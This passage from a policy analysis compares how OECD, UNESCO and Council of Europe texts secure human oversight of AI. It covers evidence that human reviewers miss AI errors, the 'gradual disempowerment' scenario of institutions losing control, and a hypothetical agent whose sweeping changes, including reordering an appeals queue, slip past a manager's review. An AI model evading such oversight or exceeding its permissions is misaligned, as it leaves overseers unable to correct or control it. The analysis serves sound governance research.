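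The Conference could still close two of these gaps. It will decide the format of the reports and must adopt its own rules of procedure within a year of the convention's entry into force. It could require governments to publish their reports and answer specific questions. But it must adopt the rules by consensus, so one government that keeps objecting can block demanding ones.

Even if the convention entered into force in April 2027, the rules would not be due until April 2028 and the first reports from governments until April 2029. The OECD has to report to its Council again at about that time.

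Article 26 could matter more in practice, because it deals with checks inside each country. It requires every government to have one or more bodies that oversee compliance with the convention. These bodies must be independent and impartial, with enough power, expertise and money to do the job. Governments can use an existing data protection authority, equality body or human rights institution, or set up a new one. This institutional oversight is useful because a regulator with the power to demand documents could ask a welfare agency how many of its system's proposals the caseworkers had rejected, and could sit next to them while they worked.

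The convention's drafters left some room for weaker arrangements by taking independence to mean enough distance from the relevant parts of the government and parliament, and by accepting that the oversight body may sit within a government department. A unit inside the ministry that runs the welfare system would need very strong guarantees to criticize that ministry. The bodies oversee compliance with the convention, which does not itself require human oversight, so a regulator that found caseworkers approving everything in seconds would have to argue that the safeguards in Article 15 were not effective, or rely on some other law.

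### The HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe has also produced a method, HUDERIA, for assessing the risks of individual AI systems. The committee that negotiated the convention adopted it in November 2024. Public bodies and companies can use it for the risk assessments that Article 16 requires governments to provide for, but it has no legal force and governments can choose another method.

An assessment has four parts. The organization first looks at the system's purpose, design and setting to see where it might affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It then identifies and consults the people who might be affected. Next it estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be, considering its scale, the number of people it would reach and whether it is reversible. Finally it plans how to prevent or reduce the harms and provide a remedy for those that remain. The organization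 should repeat the assessment as the system or its setting changes.

Human oversight can enter at two points. How staff use a system affects how likely a mistake is to reach a claimant, and human review is an obvious measure to include in the plan. Reversibility is also a criterion, as in UNESCO's clause on decisions that are hard to undo, but here it helps determine how serious a risk is and does not by itself reserve the decision for a person.

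HUDERIA is the only one of the convention's follow-up tools that anyone can use today, because it does not depend on ratification. Its weakness, like that of UNESCO's impact assessment, is that the organization doing the assessment usually wants to use the system. The convention's Explanatory Report suggests two partial remedies in its commentary on Article 16, neither of them compulsory. Independent auditors may get access to parts of an AI system for testing, and organizations may report harmful effects publicly where appropriate.

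### Governments or experts?

The Council of Europe monitors some of its other treaties much more closely. The Istanbul Convention, its treaty on violence against women, has a group of 10 to 15 independent experts called GREVIO. The governments that have joined the treaty elect the members, who do not represent their countries. GREVIO sends each government a questionnaire, gathers information from campaigners and national human rights bodies, visits the country, and publishes a report. A separate committee of governments can then recommend what the country should do. If GREVIO receives reliable information about a serious or persistent pattern of violence, it can start an inquiry without waiting for the next regular evaluation.

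Visits by experts would make a great difference in checking human oversight. A government can truthfully report that an official approves every decision to stop a benefit, but an expert who spent a morning in the office could see that the official approves forty of them an hour. Experts also have less reason to be gentle than other governments do. A government that criticizes a neighbour at the Conference of the Parties knows that its own report comes up next, and that it may need the neighbour's support on something else that week.

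But independent experts cost money, and they can interpret duties more broadly than governments intended, which probably puts some states off joining. The AI convention's negotiators wanted countries outside Europe to join, and several of these are not used to the Council of Europe's monitoring. The negotiators may have chosen a softer procedure partly for this reason, although no public record shows that they rejected a tougher one.

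The AI Convention's form as a framework convention with broad principles doesn't explain its lack of experts. The Council of Europe's framework convention on national minorities is just as general, yet it has an advisory committee of independent experts that visits countries and gives an opinion on each one. The AI Conference can seek expert advice where appropriate and work with non-governmental organizations. If it used both powers fully, it could come close to an expert review without a change to the treaty, but that would again depend on the governments under review.

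The European Court of Human Rights could fill part of the gap, and it can do more for an individual than any of the other procedures. Suppose an AI system wrongly stops someone's benefit in Albania and the appeal goes to an official who approves whatever the system decides. The claimant would first have to go through the Albanian courts. If that failed, the claimant could ask the Court to find that the procedure was unfair or that the state had interfered with their property, since the Court treats many welfare entitlements as property. A judgment against Albania would be binding, and the Committee of Ministers would supervise how Albania carried it out.

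But the Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights and can't enforce the AI convention. It can use the AI convention and its Explanatory Report as evidence of what European governments consider acceptable. The Court could settle whether one person received a fair review, but it couldn't monitor whether governments in general provide one, because it can't open an investigation by itself or inspect an agency that nobody has complained about. A case can also take many years. The Court can't hear cases against signatories outside Europe, or against the EU, because the EU hasn't joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

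### Three incomplete systems

None of the three organizations has an outside body that checks each country's conduct on AI at fixed intervals and publishes what it finds:

| | OECD | UNESCO | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Governments supply most of the information; a committee of governments reports | Governments report on themselves; UNESCO helps to diagnose countries that take part | Governments report to one another; national bodies must be independent |
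| Regularity | Survey twice a year; full report by 2029, then at least every ten years | Reports usually every four years; readiness assessments when a country and a donor agree | First report within two years of joining, then "periodically"; no fixed meetings |
| Publicity | Public database and company reports; 2024 report to the Council marked for official use | Readiness reports are public and name weaknesses | No duty to publish governments' reports |
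| Consequences | Advice, and changes to the text | Advice and practical help | Non-binding recommendations; national bodies may have stronger powers |
| Information on human oversight | Company questionnaire since May 2026, for AI agents only | A section of the Ethical Impact Assessment, now in pilots | None specifically; the Conference could ask for it |
| Record | Three implementation reports and about 25 company reports by the end of 2025 | Assessments under way in more than 70 countries | None, apart from the HUDERIA method |

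The OECD has the most extensive record. It has gathered information from governments twice a year since 2020 and has published more of it than anyone else. But most of that information is about which policies exist, and the company reports, which now cover some human oversight, are voluntary and unaudited. UNESCO has gone further in describing individual countries' weaknesses, which gives their governments something definite to fix, but its coverage depends on which countries volunteer and who funds the work.

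The convention has the greatest potential, mainly because Article 26 provides for national oversight. Unlike an international conference, a national regulator can check the same welfare agency every year and, if domestic law allows, fine it. This potential has yet to be realised. Only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have ratified the convention, and neither has to report yet.

The most obvious gap would be easy to close, because none of the three organizations would have to amend its text to ask governments about human oversight. The OECD could add a few questions to the survey it already sends twice a year, UNESCO could add them to its guidelines for governments' reports, and the Conference of the Parties could put them in its first reporting format. The three organizations might ask which public decisions an AI system makes or recommends, how many of these a person reviews, how long the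 review takes and how often the reviewer disagrees with the system.

If caseworkers reject only one in a thousand of an AI system's proposals, the system may be excellent or the caseworkers may not be reading the files. An agency could find out which by mixing in some cases with known mistakes and counting how many the caseworkers catch. None of the three texts requires a government to run such a test, or to disclose the result if it does.

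## Do the texts protect human authority, or only a check on single decisions?

The three texts mostly protect a check on single decisions. A government could comply fully with all of them, have a trained person review every important output, and still end up with agencies that nobody could run without AI. The check is also less reliable than it sounds, because reviewers miss many of the mistakes they are meant to catch.

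### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and guidance, on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with research on how people actually use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches requires.

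An agency can easily get around a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves the results. Discretion gives people real power, but they often use it badly. London police officers checking live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges using risk scores, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's output led people to trust wrong recommendations more, even though explanation is supposed to make oversight more meaningful.

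Green's second criticism is that the promise of human oversight makes bad systems acceptable and shifts blame onto frontline staff. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then told critics it was only a "second opinion". After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Under UNESCO's rule that responsibility must rest with people or legal entities, an agency could not blame the algorithm but could still blame the caseworker.

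Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Of the three texts, the UNESCO Recommendation comes closest, since it calls on public bodies to justify their use of AI and let citizens take part in impact assessments. But it doesn't require them to wait for public approval or to show that their reviewers catch mistakes.

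Green's evidence predates ChatGPT, but newer experiments support the same conclusion. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors averaged 73.3 percent and the others 84.9 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

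The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that the doctors failed to filter out much of the bad advice. The age of the model (GPT-4o) matters little because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 study in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, some from a system that used both and strongly favoured men, and the rest received none. The researchers told participants that relying on the second system might lead them to discriminate, but those who received its advice followed it just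 as often as others followed the fair system's.

Money partly explains this result. Participants' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed, and the discriminatory system predicted performance more accurately (over 91 percent against under 85), so ignoring it could have cost them money. This probably makes the experiment more realistic, since employees face the same conflict at work. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

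### Do competence, training and authority help?

The best reply to Green is that these reviewers worked under poor conditions, and that the strongest passages in the texts call for better ones. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report recommends "competence, training and authority", and UNESCO's Recommendation asks for a member of staff who can correct a decision. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

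*Competence* helps a good deal. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
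|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still erred in more than half of the cases where the advice was bad. Radiologists might quickly lose trust in a real product that gave bad advice that often. A more recent simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more senior trainees were much less susceptible to bad advice, though its sample of 20 trainee radiologists is very small.

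Laboratory studies may also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. In many of the nine, paid online workers judged matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. A caseworker with ten years' experience is more like the experts, but a caseworker who has only ninety seconds per file has the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

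The evidence for *training* is weaker. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. Green cites older research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

Authority is necessary but does little by itself. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment could reject any recommendation without asking anyone, but they wanted better guidance on when to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work. A manager who questions every rejection adds that kind of work.

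Paying people to be careful is not an easy fix either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct answers did not raise reviewers' overall accuracy, though it seemed to help on harder examples, where AI makes more mistakes.

The more promising measures concern how people do the work, and none of the three texts mentions them. Green reports that reviewers do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. At the welfare agency, a caseworker might have to write "stop" or "continue" on each file before seeing the system's proposal. Agencies rarely adopt this step voluntarily, presumably because it would take much of the time they hoped to save.

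So the conditions in the texts would make reviewers better, but not reliable. It is less clear how much this matters for human authority, because a person can be in charge and still make mistakes. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' choices reflected their own preferences about as much with an AI system as without one. In that sense the professionals kept their authority, and some used it to discriminate. Better reviewers would mean fewer wrongly stopped benefits, but might not change who is in charge.

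### Losing authority one good decision at a time

Suppose the welfare agency oversees individual decisions well, giving each caseworker an hour per file, proper training and a manager who welcomes refusals. The ministry above it uses AI to forecast spending, draft the eligibility rules, brief the minister and answer questions from parliament. A competent person then reviews every stopped payment, but under rules that an AI system drafted. If the minister wants different rules, the same system advises on which are feasible.

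*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions in roughly this way, without any AI system rebelling. It gives two reasons why institutions serve people. One is deliberate control, such as voting. The other, which it suggests may matter more, is that institutions need people. A state depends on workers who pay tax, on police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and on officials who apply the law with some judgment. If AI does more of this work, the state needs its citizens less and has less reason to look after them, even if elections continue. The paper compares this to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

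Reviewing decisions does little about this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that institutions can drift away from human interests while each AI system does what its instructions require, so a reviewer may find nothing to reject. The review of complex government systems may itself come to depend on AI. Oversight is also expensive, so a company that insists on it may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible remedy, but they expect limits on AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the incentive to evade such limits grows with their cost.

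This is a forecast, and parts of it are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they combine gradual disempowerment with an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states also has a counterexample in Norway, which earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found any. If so, dependence on AI need not end human authority, but what governments put in place beforehand matters.

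The objection to the three texts holds even without the catastrophe, as long as an institution can become unable to operate without its AI systems. Once the agency has lost the staff who knew how to assess claims by hand, the director still has the power to switch the system off, but using it would leave the agency unable to assess claims.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument also supports international rules, because limits work much less well if only some countries adopt them. The lack of joint commitments from the United States and China is therefore a bigger problem for human authority than for the review of benefit decisions, which one country can organize alone.

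### What the texts offer against dependence

The convention goes furthest in protecting human authority, through two articles that do not concern the review of outputs. One of them, Article 5, requires governments to take measures aimed at preventing anyone from using AI systems to undermine democratic institutions and processes, including the separation of powers and judicial independence. Governments must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

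Article 5 works best against deliberate interference, such as a foreign government flooding an election with fake videos. It fits less well when a ministry's staff gradually lose the ability to write its rules, because the ministry isn't using AI to undermine anything. But the commentary allows a broader reading. In it, the Council of Europe suggests that governments look at risks to "effective oversight of the executive branch", and says democracy assumes that people have the "capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf". If members of parliament can't follow a bill without asking the kind of system that drafted it, they have arguably lost some of that capacity. A government that wanted to address this loss could cite Article 5, but it could probably also satisfy the article by saying that its elections were fair and its courts independent.

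Under Article 16, each government must assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the convention's most direct protection of collective authority, because it concerns whether a society uses an AI system at all. For instance, a government could ban AI judges no matter how accurate they were or how many people reviewed their judgments.

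However, governments only have to assess the need for a ban, and each decides for itself which uses are incompatible. Article 16 also deals with particular uses, so AI forecasts, briefings and drafting might each pass the assessment even if together they leave the minister with little to decide. And a ban gets harder to impose the longer a government waits. For example, it is easier to prohibit AI judges while there are still enough human ones.

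Kulveit and colleagues name three things that tie a state to its citizens: tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. The convention covers courts and ordinary policing, but it does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI, so it does little about a state that comes to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of taxes on wages. It also excludes national defence, although a soldier's ability to refuse an order is one of the oldest limits on state power, and it lets governments exempt national security.

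UNESCO's "inclusive public oversight" could in principle reach further, because the public can question whether an agency should use a system at all, and UNESCO makes no exception for armies or intelligence services. It fits the problem better than anything in the OECD text. But UNESCO does not define the term, so a government could call a consultation page public oversight. UNESCO also does not give the public the power to stop a system, whereas Green's proposal would.

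The OECD's clause on overriding or safely decommissioning AI systems covers those that are risky or misbehave, so it doesn't directly address dependence on systems that work as intended. The word "safely" might still cover such dependence. If families would go hungry while a welfare agency rebuilt its manual process, the agency can't safely decommission its AI system. On this reading, it should keep enough staff and knowledge to manage without the system. This is a reasonable use of the word, though nothing suggests that the OECD meant it.

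None of the texts expressly requires an institution to stay able to work without AI. Such a requirement would be fairly easy to write and to check. For example, an agency could process a random week's cases by hand every year and publish how long it took. For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and AI's role in forming policy. These figures would be a better measure of human authority than the number of outputs with a reviewer's signature, though they would be hard to define and companies might not want to supply them.

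### Agents with few checkpoints

AI agents raise both objections, because they make reviewers' work harder and take over more of what an institution does. Suppose the welfare agency asks an agent on Friday to find out why its appeals take so long and fix the problem. By Monday the agent has merged two databases, rewritten the letters to claimants and changed the order in which appeals reach staff. It presents a two-page summary, and a manager approves it.

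UNESCO reserves certain final decisions for people, and the Explanatory Report recommends reviewing decisions, but it is hard to say what the "decision" was here. The agent made thousands of small choices, and one of them may have pushed disabled claimants to the back of the queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the usual models of human oversight are built around a system that produces an output and a person who receives it. The OECD's current phrase, "human agency and oversight", fits this case better than its earlier one, "human determination".

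Reviewing the result is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that didn't show. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. The manager with the two-page summary would probably be no better at finding them.

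The research institute Data & Society (2026) studied agents in a computational biology laboratory and distinguished three ways of overseeing them. People can audit what an agent did afterwards, monitor it while it works, or steer it by setting its task, limits and permissions before it starts. The researchers found each necessary but limited. Steering is the closest to authority, because people decide in advance what the agent may do. The three texts barely cover steering. The main exception is the Explanatory Report's suggestion of built-in limits that a system can't override. In the example, such a limit might have let the agent study the appeals process but not reorder the queue.

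Overseeing AI agents may also make people worse at overseeing them. The review *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects agents to decades of research on automation and argues that continued use erodes the skills overseers need. It also warns of a feedback loop in which training on poor oversight reinforces the problem. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern on a larger scale. If the review is right, requiring competence at appointment isn't enough, because even a well-trained overseer needs regular practice without the agent.

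There is still little evidence on the oversight of agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual. Programmers and biologists are also unusual overseers because they can often test an agent's work, whereas a caseworker has no test that shows whether stopping a benefit was right.

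Of the three organizations, the OECD has published the clearest account of what agents are. Its working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares existing definitions and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post by OECD experts about the paper, describes agentic AI as systems of several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods and are designed to work "with minimal human supervision".

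This description is in tension with the OECD's own principle 1.2(b). If a product's purpose is to need little supervision, a developer can argue that little supervision is "appropriate to the context". The paper is descriptive and doesn't endorse that argument, but it doesn't resolve the tension either, and the post leaves safeguards to later work.

The OECD has not changed the Principles to deal with agents. Its May 2026 questionnaire for companies is the closest it has come to a new account of oversight. The questionnaire includes an item on taking back authority delegated to an agent, which is closer to human authority than anything in the Principles, but it is only a question. UNESCO's 2021 text and the 2024 convention also apply to agents unchanged.

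In the same post, the experts suggest that policymakers could classify agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact. The OECD could use categories like these to recommend which actions an agent should never take without a person's approval, and how long it may run before someone must review its actions.
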